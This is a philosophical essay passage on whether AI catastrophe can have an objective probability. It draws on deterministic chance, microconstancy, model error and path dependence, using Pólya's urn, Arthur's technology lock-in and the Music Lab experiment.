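Under Wong's definition, a contingent outcome must have an objective probability, so critics who said that AI catastrophe is contingent and therefore has no such probability would contradict themselves. But critics don't have to accept the definition. Wong recommends it because it allows contingency to come in degrees, gives history a role, and guarantees that a contingent outcome could have been otherwise, but he admits that a rival account by Desjardins, based on path dependence, does all of this too. A definition also cannot show that any particular outcome has an objective probability, only that an outcome without one should not be called contingent.

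Determinism makes this problem severe. A deterministic world replayed from exactly the same starting point always ends the same way, so nothing is contingent if the modal range contains only such replays. Wong sets the issue aside for lack of space, but suggests that hidden variables or a coarser description of the scenarios might solve it.

### The case against chance in a deterministic world

If the chance that a coin lands heads is already 0 or 1, it cannot also be 50%. Asked how to reconcile the two, David Lewis answered that "it can't be done".

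Emery traces this view to the idea that the past is fixed and the future is open. Once a silver atom has passed through the magnets, the chance that it went up is 0 or 1, even if Sally hasn't looked at the result. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature fix the future too, so the chance that the next atom will go up is also 0 or 1.

We recognise chance by its connections to other things, including belief, possibility and the laws of nature. Schaffer (2007), in *Deterministic Chance?*, argues in detail that only chances of 0 and 1 fit those connections in a deterministic world. Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, sets out the reasoning step by step but rejects the conclusion.

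The connection with belief comes from Lewis. Let H be the complete history of the world up to now, L the laws of nature, and C the degrees of belief a reasonable person would start with. The chance of an event E should then equal the confidence this person would have in E after learning H and L:

Ch(E) = C(E | H and L)

If the world is deterministic, H and L together entail either that E will happen or that it won't. Someone who knew both would be certain whether E will happen, so the chance of E must be 1 or 0.

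Schaffer makes a similar argument from possibility. If an event has some chance of happening and some chance of not happening, there must be two possible worlds with the same laws and the same history so far, one in which it happens and one in which it doesn't. Determinism allows only one of these worlds. Schaffer also argues that the laws and the history should entail the chances, and deterministic laws seem to entail only chances of zero or one.

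If Schaffer is right and our world is deterministic, 20% could still be a sensible credence in AI catastrophe, but it could not be the objective chance of one.

Glynn replies that physics is not the only science with laws. Under Mendel's laws of genetics, if two pea plants each carry two different versions of the gene for shape and of the gene for colour, each of their offspring has a 0.25 chance of carrying matching versions of both. Those laws don't require the underlying physics to be indeterministic. Lewis held that the laws of nature are those in the system that best balances simplicity, informativeness and fit with what actually happens. Glynn argues that adding Mendel's laws makes the system much more informative, because physics does not directly describe peas. By Lewis's own standard, they would then be real laws, and the 0.25 would be a real chance.

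This works well for peas, because biologists have crossed many of them. No comparable law describes what happens when companies release powerful AI systems. Emery's alternative account has the same problem. For Emery, chances are the probabilities that explain frequencies. This lets Sally's counterpart speak of chances even though hidden features decide where her atoms go, but AI catastrophes have no frequency to explain.

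This disagreement is partly about words. *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* points out that someone who denies that deterministic worlds contain chances can still agree that roundabouts make accidents less probable. They would just call the probability "epistemic", meaning that it reflects limited information. The practical question is whether such a probability has a correct value, so that a forecaster's estimate could be wrong.

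### A history that branches only at the large scale

List and Pivato try to show how a system could have real chances at a higher level even if it is deterministic at a lower one. At the lower level, a state includes every physical detail, and a history is the path the system takes from state to state. A history is deterministic if its course up to any moment allows only one continuation. The higher level groups many detailed states together, much as "liquid water" covers countless arrangements of molecules.

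Histories that always differ in detail can look the same at the higher level for a while and then separate. List and Pivato give an example with five deterministic histories drawn as curves. When they round every value to the nearest whole number, the five coincide for the first nine steps and then diverge, so the rounded history branches even though none of the exact histories does.

They accept nearly all of Schaffer's requirements, replacing only the one about causation, and apply them at each level separately. The "complete history up to now" of a large-scale system is then its large-scale history. If that history allows two continuations, a person who knew all of it could still be uncertain which would follow, so the argument from belief no longer shows that the chance must be 0 or 1. They think Schaffer reaches the opposite result because he uses lower-level facts to answer a higher-level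 question.

One objection is that anyone who could learn the lower-level facts would use them, so ignoring them looks like deliberate ignorance. List and Pivato answer with a pair of dice. Before a gambler throws, the chance of a double one is 1/36. After the throw, if a screen hides the dice from you, you should still give a double one a probability of 1/36, but only because you can't see them. Someone who knew the large-scale history so far would know the result after the throw but not before it. They argue that we would lose this distinction if every probability above a deterministic base were mere ignorance. An opponent might say that both cases are ignorance and that one is just easier to remove. Still, the distinction is useful, and it matches how people ordinarily talk about chance.

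They also prove that observing a system at one level can never show whether it is deterministic at lower levels. Any system that branches could have a deterministic level beneath it. For example, the lower level could consist of a "book", which records the whole history of the higher level in advance, and a "clock", which marks the current point in that history. The clock advances predictably, but the higher level still appears to branch. Conversely, any deterministic system could have an indeterministic level beneath it whose random details make no difference higher up. If real chance required indeterminism at the lowest level, whether AI catastrophe had a chance between 0 and 1 would depend on a question in physics that may have no answer and has little to do with AI.

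The drawback of this solution is that it makes chances relative to a level of description. List and Pivato claim that, once we have chosen a level, the chances at that level do not depend on anyone's opinion, but they do not claim that any level is the objectively correct one.

### Four micro-states

Even if we accept all this, we may not get a numerical probability of catastrophe. Suppose that the laws are deterministic and that a large-scale description of the world, M, fits exactly four detailed states, or micro-states. Micro-states m₁, m₂ and m₃ lead to catastrophe, and m₄ does not. The chance of catastrophe given the world's micro-state is therefore either 1 or 0, but given only M, either outcome is possible.

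It is tempting to say that the chance of catastrophe given M is 3/4. But to get a probability, we have to give each micro-state a weight, with the four weights adding up to 1:

P(catastrophe | M) = w₁ + w₂ + w₃

Suppose three of four micro-states lead to catastrophe and the fourth, m₄, does not. If each has a weight of 1/4, the probability of catastrophe is 3/4. If m₄ has a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the probability is 0.3. If m₄ has a weight of 0.1 and the others 0.3 each, it is 0.9. Without the weights, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

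Equal weights depend on how we count the micro-states, so they are not a neutral choice. Suppose m₄ covers two states that differ only in the position of one air molecule. There are now five micro-states, and equal weights lower the probability of catastrophe from 3/4 to 3/5 just because we described a harmless situation in more detail.

List and Pivato's model does not specify which weights to use. In their main example, a fixed rule repeatedly replaces a number s between 0 and 1 with 2s if s is at most ½, and with 2 − 2s otherwise. The higher-level description records only whether the number is in the lower half (A) or the upper half (B). Starting from 1/7, the numbers run 1/7, 2/7, 4/7, 6/7, 2/7, 4/7, which gives A, A, B, B, A, B. Every sequence of As and Bs comes from some starting number, and sequences of the same length come from starting intervals of equal width. If intervals of equal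 width are equally probable, the letters behave exactly like tosses of a fair coin.

In a footnote, however, List and Pivato acknowledge that the same system allows many other sets of chances. They call theirs the most "natural" because it stays the same if we swap A and B, and say they do not need to show that it is unique. That is fair, since they aimed to prove that chances between 0 and 1 can exist in a deterministic world. But someone who wants to know the probability of catastrophe also needs a reason to choose one set of chances over the others.

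The same appeal to symmetry would give 1/2 for M, not 3/4. At the large scale, M has two possible continuations, catastrophe and no catastrophe, and if their chances must stay the same when we swap them, each gets 1/2. To get 3/4, we have to treat the four micro-states as interchangeable, and nothing in the large-scale description supports that.

Evidence might supply the weights instead. In a later paper, *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics* (2015), List and Pivato propose that scientists assume as many symmetries as the evidence allows, for example that the laws are the same from one day to the next, and then estimate probabilities from observed frequencies. Evidence can refute such an assumption. For instance, astronomers have found that the background radiation left over from the early universe is not exactly the same in every direction. If we could start the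 world from M a thousand times, without controlling the micro-state, and about 750 runs ended in catastrophe, we would have good reason to accept 3/4 as the probability of catastrophe, even if we knew nothing about the micro-states. But we can't rerun the world to observe how often AI leads to catastrophe.

Fundamental physics might also supply the weights. *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws* (2020) calls the nature of chance in a deterministic world "an open problem" for people who think that laws do more than summarise what happens. It proposes a law that selects a single initial quantum state of the universe, from which a uniform distribution over more specific states follows mathematically. If that is correct, nature may provide weights, though nobody could trace them forward to the decisions of an AI company. Hagar and Sergioli (2011) also argue in *Counting Steps*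 that even if a preferred set of weights makes some group of states overwhelmingly probable, we still need a reason to expect that we will observe states from that group more often than others.

As with the routes to catastrophe, the weights do not matter if every micro-state leads to the same outcome. In some systems, the dynamics also make very different weights yield almost the same probability. This idea goes back to the mathematician Henri Poincaré, and Myrvold (2010) draws on it in *Deterministic Laws and Epistemic Chances* to explain how games of chance can have chances under deterministic laws. A forecaster who wanted to defend a probability of 3/4 in this way would have to show that the development of AI resembles such a game.

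## Sensitivity to small causes

Someone who calls the future of AI contingent may mean that small causes could change it, such as a late shipment of chips or one researcher taking a job at a rival company. Ben-Menahem (1997), in *Historical contingency*, defines an event as more contingent, and less necessary, the more sensitive it is to initial conditions. A conference abstract, *Necessity and Possibility in Science*, calls this the most prevalent approach in the epistemology of the historical sciences.

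The definition separates contingency from chance, since an outcome can be extremely sensitive to small changes in its causes even if those causes fully determine it. It also lets historians say that human action makes a difference without settling whether people have free will.

An event can depend on an earlier one without being sensitive to small changes in it. Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, begins with Suzy, who throws a large rock at a fragile bottle and shatters it. Nobody else is around to throw one, so the bottle would not have broken without her throw. But a slightly heavier rock or a slightly slower throw would also have broken it. The result of a coin toss is far more sensitive, because a tiny change in the flick can change heads to tails.

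Sensitivity also depends on how we describe the event, which Ben-Menahem discusses in *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009). A war between European powers at some point in the 1910s may have been hard to avoid, even if a war starting in the summer of 1914 depended on where an assassin was standing. Northcott's *Historical Necessity* (2026) also defines necessity by causal sensitivity, and concludes that necessity is a property of historical explanations rather than of history itself. On this view, the claim that AI catastrophe is inevitable is incomplete until the speaker specifies which changes would not prevent it.

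An outcome this sensitive can still have a stable probability, meaning one that barely moves when the starting conditions change slightly. In roulette, for example, a small change in the spin can flip the outcome from red to black while hardly changing the probability of either.

### Why a wheel has a stable probability

Philosophers call this explanation the method of arbitrary functions. *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions* (de Canson 2022) traces it to Johannes von Kries in 1886 and Poincaré in 1896. The mathematician Eberhard Hopf developed it in the 1930s, and Strevens gives a modern version in *Probability Out Of Determinism*.

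Suppose a wheel has alternating red and black sectors of equal size, and the initial speed of a spin completely determines where the wheel stops. If we mark every possible speed red or black according to its result, we get narrow alternating bands, because a slightly faster spin carries the wheel into the next sector. Any small range of speeds that covers several bands contains about as many red speeds as black ones. Strevens calls this property microconstancy, and calls the constant proportion, here 1/2, the strike ratio. If a third of the sectors were red, the strike ratio for red would be 1/3. A wheel that wobbled as it turned might not be microconstant.

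We also need an assumption about how fast people spin the wheel, which we can draw as a curve showing how probable different speeds are. The probability of red is then the share of the area under the curve that lies over red bands. If the curve is nearly flat across any two neighbouring bands, red and black get almost equal shares of each pair, and so of the total. This is true whether the curve peaks at high speeds or low ones, so a strong croupier and a tired one will both get red about half the time.

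Successive results can be independent even when the speeds are not. A croupier who gradually tires will tend to follow one slow spin with another, but if the joint distribution of the two speeds is smooth, knowing the colour of one spin does not help predict the next.

### How smooth the curve has to be

De Canson points out that the two assumptions trade off against each other. The narrower the bands, the more irregular the curve can be. We can put numbers on this by looking at the total distance the wheel turns, measured in full turns. Let each sector have width d, and let the curve for the distance have a single peak of height M. Up to the peak, each sector holds at least as much probability as the one before it, and after the peak each holds no more than the one before. If we add up the red sectors and subtract the black ones, most of the total cancels. What remains cannot exceed the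 probability in the fullest sector, which is at most M × d. Red and black therefore differ by at most M × d, and each differs from 1/2 by at most half of that:

|P(red) − 1/2| ≤ M × d / 2

With 36 sectors, d is 1/36 of a turn. If the distance has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 turns, M is about 0.04 and the bound is about 0.0006. The probability of red is then between 49.94% and 50.06% wherever the distribution is centred, so a forecaster who misjudged the average distance by fifty turns would still get almost exactly the right probability.

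If a machine spins the wheel so precisely that the standard deviation is 0.02 turns, less than the width of a sector, then M is about 20 and the bound rises to about 0.28. The probability of red could then be anywhere from 22% to 78%. With an exactly normal distribution, it would still be within about five percentage points of 50%, but with other single-peaked curves of the same height it could be much further away. To work out the probability, we would need to know the shape of the curve and where its peak was.

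### A single threshold

Some outcomes have only one boundary. Suppose AI catastrophe happens if and only if the most careful company's lead over its rivals is shorter than six months. If a forecaster's distribution for the lead is normal, with a mean of six months and a standard deviation of four months, the probability of catastrophe is 50%. Lowering the mean to four months, a shift of half a standard deviation, raises the probability to about 69%, and raising the mean to eight months lowers it to about 31%. Moving the wheel's distribution by half a standard deviation, or five turns, makes no noticeable difference to the probability of red.

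The colour on the wheel is much more sensitive to small causes than the outcome with the threshold. Every spin is close to a boundary between red and black, whereas losing a day would not endanger a company with a two-year lead. The colour is therefore more contingent by Ben-Menahem's definition, yet its probability is far more stable. A probability is stable only if the outcome flips many times, and evenly, across the range of starting conditions that we cannot rule out.

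### Where the starting distribution comes from

The probability of red depends very little on the distribution of speeds, but the argument still has to start from one. Hopf observed that the bands become narrower at higher speeds, so the curve doesn't have to be as smooth. In the limit of infinite speed, any curve will do. Strevens objects that people don't spin wheels infinitely fast, and that what would happen if they did is irrelevant to real wheels.

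Strevens's own account relies on how often different speeds actually occur. Red has a probability of 1/2 if the strike ratio is 1/2 and the speeds are smoothly distributed in nearly all long series of actual spins. The smoothness must also be robust, meaning that the distribution would probably still have been smooth in slightly different circumstances. To show why a frequency alone is not enough, Strevens imagines the United States of Chimerica, which has had 200 presidents, 20 of them called James. If there had been more elections, the proportion of Jameses would not have been especially likely to stay at 10%, because nothing about the elections explains that rate.

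An AI catastrophe would happen at most once, so there is no long series to examine. Strevens allows that we could drop the requirement for a long actual series, which would let a coin have a probability in a world with only 20 tosses. But there would still have to be many occasions when someone could have tossed a coin, and facts about human arms that explain why the spin speeds would have been smoothly distributed. For AI, it is unclear what the equivalent occasions are, or what would make their starting conditions smoothly distributed.

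Rosenthal defines the probability of an event without frequencies, as roughly the proportion of possible initial states that lead to it, provided the proportion is about the same in every part of the range that is not too small. This definition fits single events better, but it needs a way to measure sets of states, much as the four micro-states needed weights. Wolfgang Schwarz similarly complains that Strevens, in a book on the subject, never asks what the measure over starting states represents. But the problem is less serious for a wheel than for the four micro-states. If we gradually stretch the scale on which we measure speed, neighbouring red and black bands stretch by almost the same amount, and the proportion stays close to 1/2.

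De Canson denies that the physics of a system can make its probabilities objective. The method gives a frequency if the curve describes how often different speeds occur, and a credence if it describes someone's beliefs about the speed. The same reasoning works where nothing moves. If an urn contains six numbered balls and the odd ones are painted white, anyone who gives balls 1, 3 and 5 a probability of 0.1 each should give white a probability of 0.3.

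De Canson seems to be right about this, but the method can still settle disagreements. Two people may disagree widely about how strong the croupier is, but if they accept the same physics and their beliefs about the speed are reasonably smooth, they have to agree on the probability of red. *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* bases its account of chance on such reasonable credences. If AI catastrophe were like red on the wheel, people who agreed about how the process worked could not reasonably give estimates as far apart as 5% and 50%.

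### Does history resemble a wheel?

In a 1906 essay, the sociologist Max Weber used von Kries's ideas to judge which causes had mattered in history. Weber thought the two shots fired in Berlin in March 1848 mattered little to the revolution that followed, because in the conditions of the time almost any incident would have set it off. He thought the Greek victory at Marathon mattered a great deal, because Greek culture would probably have developed very differently under Persian rule. He did not think historians could turn such judgments into numbers.

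*Possible Uses of Counterfactual Thought Experiments in History* (2014) also defends imagining alternative histories as a way to weigh causes. To decide that Marathon mattered, a historian needs only to compare a history in which the Greeks won with one in which they lost. To show that history resembled a wheel, the historian would have to consider a vast number of small changes and find that the outcome alternated evenly among them.

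Strevens believes microconstancy may be widespread in physics and biology. In an ecosystem, unlike a wheel, each month's events produce the next month's starting conditions, as if the place where a wheel stopped set the speed of its next spin. The same is true of history, so this difference from wheels would not by itself prevent history from having stable probabilities.

Nobody can draw the red and black bands for the development of AI, so we can only infer which case it resembles. It is like a wheel in that countless small events affect who makes a discovery first, or whether an engineer's warning reaches a manager in time. Some of these events could easily tip the outcome either way, and nobody could trace how.

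However, many small causes would give catastrophe a single stable probability only if the proportion of small variations that lead to it were about the same across all the conditions we consider plausible, and it probably is not. For example, 60% of the variations might lead to catastrophe if it is very hard to give AI systems the goals we intend, but only 5% if it is easy. The probability would then be stable within each case, but the overall probability would still depend on how likely the hard case was.

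Large decisions can also act as thresholds, as the committee's vote does in *AI 2027*. The forum post *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* argues that existential risk depends on decisions and failures of governance, including failures to respond to a danger, as well as on outside threats. If a few such decisions matter most, their probabilities will not average out as the effects of small causes might.

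The people making these decisions also care about the result. Strevens imagines a trickster who controls a wheel well enough to get red 75% of the time. The trickster's speeds are concentrated in the red bands, so the strike ratio of 1/2 no longer gives the probability of red. Red may still have a probability of about 0.75, but only if the trickster's choice of speeds has a probability distribution of its own. Governments and AI companies have much less control than the trickster, because they can't foresee the effects of every small cause. But they choose with some idea of what a ban or a rushed release would do.

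AI catastrophe is therefore probably more like a few thresholds with a lot of small-scale mixing around them than like a wheel. If we knew how hard alignment was and whether governments would cooperate, the mixing might give the rest of the process a fairly definite probability. But we cannot use the mixing to work out how likely governments are to cooperate in the first place.

### Small errors in the model

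This assumes that we know how the process works and are unsure only about where it starts. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) considers what happens when the model itself is slightly wrong. Three characters forecast the number of fish in a pond. The Demon knows the exact number of fish and the true law for how it changes from week to week. The Senior Apprentice knows the true law but has only a rough count. The Freshman has a rough count and a law that is slightly wrong.

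Let x be the number of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. By the Freshman's law, its value a week later is 4x(1 − x). This law is chaotic, meaning tiny differences at the start grow quickly. If x begins at 0.300, it is about 0.45 after eight weeks, but if it begins at 0.301, it is about 0.72. The Senior Apprentice faces a similar problem under the true law. She takes 1,024 starting values of x that fit her count and calculates what happens to each. She can't say how many fish there will be, but her probabilities are as good as her information allows.

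The Freshman does the same with his own law, whose prediction for the following week is never off by more than 0.005. The two apprentices' forecasts agree fairly well after two and four weeks, but hardly overlap after eight. By then the Freshman assigns a very low probability to what will happen and very high probabilities to things that won't. Frigg and colleagues repeated the exercise with 2,048 starting distributions, and the eight-week forecasts roughly agreed in only about a quarter of cases.

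Even the four-week forecasts are not good enough to bet on. The Freshman opens a casino that takes bets on the pond and uses these forecasts to set the odds. Nine gamblers arrive with £1,000 each. They follow simple rules and know nothing the Freshman doesn't. After 2,500 rounds, seven have at least £10,000. In simulations from all 2,048 starting distributions, every casino that began with £1 million went bankrupt within 40 rounds.

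A forecaster can allow for uncertainty about the starting point by giving probabilities instead of a single prediction. Frigg and colleagues think there is no comparable remedy for errors in the model, a problem they call the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect. They want anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction to show first that small errors in it won't cause this problem.

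After 16 and 32 weeks, however, the two forecasts look similar again, because both have spread out towards the same long-run pattern. By then the pond is more like the wheel, since it hardly matters where the process began. Frigg and colleagues warn that this may not happen in other systems. There is particular reason to doubt that it would with an AI catastrophe, because humanity could not return from extinction, whereas the pond keeps returning to similar states as fish numbers rise and fall.

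Eric Winsberg and several co-authors reject the general argument. Goodwin and Winsberg (2016), in *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, treat it as an argument by analogy and look for differences between the pond and real climate models that weaken it. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, examine the mathematical results about structural stability that Frigg and colleagues used to support their case. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if a small change in its equations changes its behaviour only a little. Nabergall and colleagues reply that a system counts as unstable if even one of the models close to it behaves in a qualitatively different way. The definition covers neither the size of the errors nor how quickly they grow. Astronomers still predict the solar system very well, even though it is structurally unstable.

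They also object to how the pond example measures closeness. They prove that we can add a small enough amount of any function to the Freshman's law and still stay within the permitted error for one week. It is therefore unsurprising that some of the resulting models soon go badly wrong, while others stay accurate for as long as we like. The example shows that a harmful small error is possible, but not that scientists often make such errors. Climate modellers report that most small changes to the structure of their models have little effect.

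Nabergall and colleagues accept that model error is sometimes the main problem. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy reached New York, a European model predicted its landfall there very accurately, while an American one predicted that the storm would head out to sea. Nabergall and colleagues conclude that we have to look at the evidence for each model separately. In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) respond that the criticisms fail and maintain that errors in a structurally unstable model limit its probability forecasts in principle.

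Winsberg's side has the stronger argument about how much the pond proves, but its advice is hard to apply to AI. Meteorologists can judge their models because they soon find out whether each forecast was right, but nobody can test a model of AI catastrophe against past ones. Such a model may also leave out a whole process, which is worse than getting an equation slightly wrong. Nabergall and colleagues mention the hole in the ozone layer, which appears in models only when scientists include chemical reactions on the surface of polar clouds. Without those reactions, no change to a model's starting conditions would have produced the hole. Similarly, a forecaster could run a model of AI development from thousands of starting points and never see a route to catastrophe that the model left out.

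## Path dependence

A process is path-dependent if earlier steps change the probabilities of later ones, so that early accidents, and often their order, affect how it ends. A series of roulette spins isn't path-dependent, because one spin doesn't change the odds of the next, but history often is. For example, a company that takes an early lead in AI can spend the extra revenue on chips and researchers, which makes it more likely to stay ahead.

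In *Historicity in biology*, Eric Cyr Desjardins (2009) argues that the most basic property of historical processes is their capacity to retain information from the past. This requires contingency in both of Beatty's senses, so more than one outcome must be possible, and the outcome must depend on what came before.

Desjardins later contrasted path dependence with dependence on initial conditions alone. Ereshefsky (2014), in *Species, Historicity, and Path Dependency*, illustrates dependence on initial conditions with a man exposed to radiation at Chernobyl, whose probability of dying from it depends largely on the dose. In a path-dependent process, the probability of an outcome also depends on events along the way and their order. Ereshefsky's example is the *E. coli* experiment, in which the twelve populations acquired different mutations in different orders. The same mutations in another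 order might not have produced the ability to live on citrate, because the last one works only if the others are already in place.

Desjardins describes path dependence in terms of probabilities on the branches of a tree, so path dependence in this sense can't be the reason an outcome lacks a probability. Some real processes could still branch like a tree but have no probabilities on their branches.

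Wong notes that economists often use a looser definition, under which a process is path-dependent if its probabilities change with its history, even if every path leads to the same outcome. In that sense, the development of AI could be path-dependent and catastrophe could still be inevitable.

### Pólya's urn

The standard mathematical example of path dependence is an urn that George Pólya used to model the spread of disease. It starts with one red ball and one black ball. You draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat forever. Each draw makes the colour drawn more likely next time.

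The share of red balls eventually settles, but at a different value each time you run the process. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) says that people outside probability theory often need a lengthy explanation of this, and that researchers in many fields have rediscovered it under names such as "lock-in". If you start with one ball of each colour, every long-run share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so there is a 10% chance that red ends up with more than 90%.

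Now suppose the first four draws are all red, so the urn holds five red balls and one black. The long-run share of red, x, then has the probability density 5x⁴, which gives

P(x > 0.9) = 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

Four draws can produce zero to four reds, and each of these five counts has a probability of 1/5. For each count, the table shows the chance that red's long-run share exceeds 90%.

| Reds in the first four draws | Chance that red ends above 90% |
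|---|---|
| 4 | 40.95% |
| 3 | 8.15% |
| 2 | 0.86% |
| 1 | 0.05% |
| 0 | 0.001% |

The chance has a definite value in every row, and the average of the five values is 10%, the same as at the start. In general, the expected future value of the chance equals its present value. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. The current share of red balls is also a martingale, as *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) notes. With five red balls and one black, the share is 5/6. The next draw will raise it to 6/7 with probability 5/6 or lower it to 5/7 with probability 1/6, so its expected value is still 5/6.

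Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, objects to using this urn as the model of path dependence, because only the number of balls of each colour matters. Drawing three reds and then a black leaves the urn with the same contents as drawing a black and then three reds. Page calls such processes "phat-dependent", an anagram of "path", and keeps "path-dependent" for those in which the order can matter too. By this standard the bacteria are path-dependent and the urn isn't. But the distinction doesn't affect whether a chance exists, since in both cases the chance can have a definite value after any given history.

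Page also distinguishes affecting the next outcome from affecting the long run. Suppose that after each draw you add a ball of the opposite colour. Each draw still changes the odds of the next, but the share of red always settles at one half, so the chance that it ends above 90% stays at zero. Page suggests that the settlement of the American West may have been similar. Which regions grew first depended on whether farmers, trappers or gold prospectors arrived first, but people would eventually have moved from Ohio to California even without the gold rush.

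### Chances at different times

Lewis (1980), in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, imagines that you enter a labyrinth at 11:00 and toss a coin to choose your way at each fork. Your chance of reaching the centre by noon changes as you go, and each figure is correct for its time. It might be 42% when you enter, fall to 26% by 11:30 after some unlucky turns, rise to 78% by 11:45 when you are close to the centre, and reach 100% when you arrive at 11:49.

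Lewis also shows how the chance at one time is related to the chance at another. The later chance of an event E equals the earlier chance of E, conditional on everything that happened in between:

Ch_later(E) = Ch_earlier(E | everything that happened in between)

This is why the values in the table average to 10%, the starting chance, when you weight each by the probability of the first four draws that lead to it.

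Some philosophers deny that chances depend on time. Eagle (2012), in *Is the Past a Matter of Chance?*, discusses Carl Hoefer's view that the chances stay the same and we only learn more about how things turned out. Eagle sides with Lewis, who holds that chances change over time, and compares "the chance" to "the prime minister", a phrase that refers to different people at different times. The two views may not be far apart. *Lewis on chance* describes a proposal in which a single set of probabilities never changes, and the chance at a given time is what those probabilities imply given the history up to then. In Pólya's urn, for example, the rule for adding balls stays the same while the chance of a red majority rises and falls.

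A stable probability does not have to be constant over time. An event's chance becomes 100% once it happens, or 0% if its deadline passes without it. If stability required constancy, only events that had been certain or impossible all along would have stable probabilities. Even the chance of heads on a fair coin toss would not be stable, because it changes from 50% to 0% or 100% when the coin lands.

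It matters whether a small error in describing the situation at a particular time would greatly change the probability at that time. In Pólya's urn, such errors have less effect as the urn fills up. If you think an urn holds five red balls and one black when it really holds four and two, you will put the chance that red ends above 90% at 41% when it is really 8%. If the urn holds 540 red balls and 60 black, miscounting by one ball changes the chance by only about five percentage points, even though red is right at the 90% boundary. Early in a path-dependent process, a forecaster may need to know the situation very precisely.

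Lewis points out that the beliefs of someone who learns from evidence can change in the same way chances do. A forecaster who raises their estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe from 10% to 20% was not necessarily wrong the first time. But if the forecaster expects next year's estimate to be 20% on average, today's estimate should also be 20%.

### How a market locks in

The economist W. Brian Arthur applied these ideas to technology in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, two technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the customers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

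At first, each customer chooses the technology they prefer. If one technology happens to get far enough ahead, its popularity outweighs the preferences of people who would otherwise have chosen the other. From then on every customer adopts it, and the market is locked in. Arthur showed that this is certain to happen eventually, but nobody can tell in advance which technology will win. The winner may be the one that would have served people worse in the long run.

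Suppose customers give up their favourite once the other technology leads by ten. Until then, A's lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each customer. If A leads by d customers, its chance of winning is

P(A wins) = (10 + d) / 20

The probability that the market locks in to A is 50% at the start, 70% when A leads by four, and 100% when A leads by ten. On average, the market locks in after 100 customers.

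The order in which customers arrive affects which technology they choose. If ten people who prefer A arrive before ten who prefer B, all twenty choose A. If the second group arrives first, all twenty choose B. If the two groups alternate, everyone chooses their favourite and neither technology dominates yet.

The result depends on each technology becoming more attractive as it spreads. If technologies in the model instead become less attractive as more people use them, the market ends up evenly divided, whatever the order of arrival.

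Arthur's model suggests one way that catastrophe could be path-dependent. Even if Barnett and colleagues are right that full automation will arrive whatever path history takes, the path might determine which kind of AI does the automating. Suppose companies choose between two designs, one easier for people to oversee, and the choice works like Arthur's market. If the industry locks into the safer design, the probability of catastrophe is 2%, and otherwise it is 30%. The overall probability is 16% at the start, 10.4% when the safer design leads by four companies, and 2% when that design wins.

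It is hard to show that a real market was path dependent. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, whose dominance the economist Paul David attributed to historical accident. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the evidence that a rival layout was better. The keyboard market developed only once, so nobody can check how often QWERTY would have won.

### Eight copies of a music market

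A mathematical result in Pemantle's survey explains why one history reveals so little. If red's long-run share in Pólya's urn turns out to be 80%, the draws look exactly like tosses of a coin with a fixed 80% chance of landing on red. Someone who sees only the colours drawn cannot tell the two apart, however long they watch. Yet the urn began with a 10% chance that red's long-run share would exceed 90%, which was never possible with the coin.

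Repeated runs would distinguish the coin from the urn, because the coin would give about 80% red every time, whereas fresh urns would give shares of red spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

Gould thought nobody could replay the tape of life, but Blount and colleagues point out in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018) that biologists have since run many small replay experiments. The sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did something similar with popular music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Most participants came from a website for teenagers.

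The site randomly assigned each person to an independent group or to one of eight "worlds". People in the independent group saw only the names of the songs and bands. People in a world also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song, but not the download counts in other worlds. Every song began with no downloads. Salganik and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, each world listed its songs from most to least downloaded, which made earlier choices more influential.

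When people could see the download counts, hits became bigger and flops did worse than in the independent group. A song's success also varied more from world to world than between separate groups of independent listeners. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. The songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly, and those they liked least rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which came 26th in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another.

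Comparing the eight worlds shows that the success of "Lockdown" in one of them owed a lot to luck. Someone who saw only that world might have concluded that the song was the best. Eight runs give only a rough idea of how much luck was involved. If a song comes first in only one of them, a standard 95% confidence interval for its chance of coming first runs from about 0.3% to 53%.

Random assignment also mattered because it supplied the kind of weights the four micro-states lacked. It determined how likely any particular mix of people was to end up in each world, so the eight results could be used to estimate a definite chance.

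### One run with unknown rules

The calculations for Pólya's urn and Arthur's market relied on known rules, and Salganik and colleagues could repeat their experiment. With AI, we have only one run and do not know the rules.

A single run can still provide evidence against some possibilities. Four reds in a row have a probability of 1/5 in Pólya's urn, but only 1/120 if each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, so they are strong evidence against the second rule. If the leading AI companies keep pulling further ahead, that is evidence against rivals always catching up. Their growing lead does not show whether they were lucky early on or had an advantage from the start.

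A small difference in the rules can have a large effect in the long run. Suppose an urn starts with one red ball and one ball of another colour, and each time you draw a ball you add 1,000 more of the same colour. The formula in *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* implies that the urn will end up almost entirely one colour, with roughly a 50% chance that red exceeds 90%. If you also add a single ball of the other colour each time, Pemantle's survey shows that the share of red must eventually settle at one half, so the chance that it ends up above 90% is zero.

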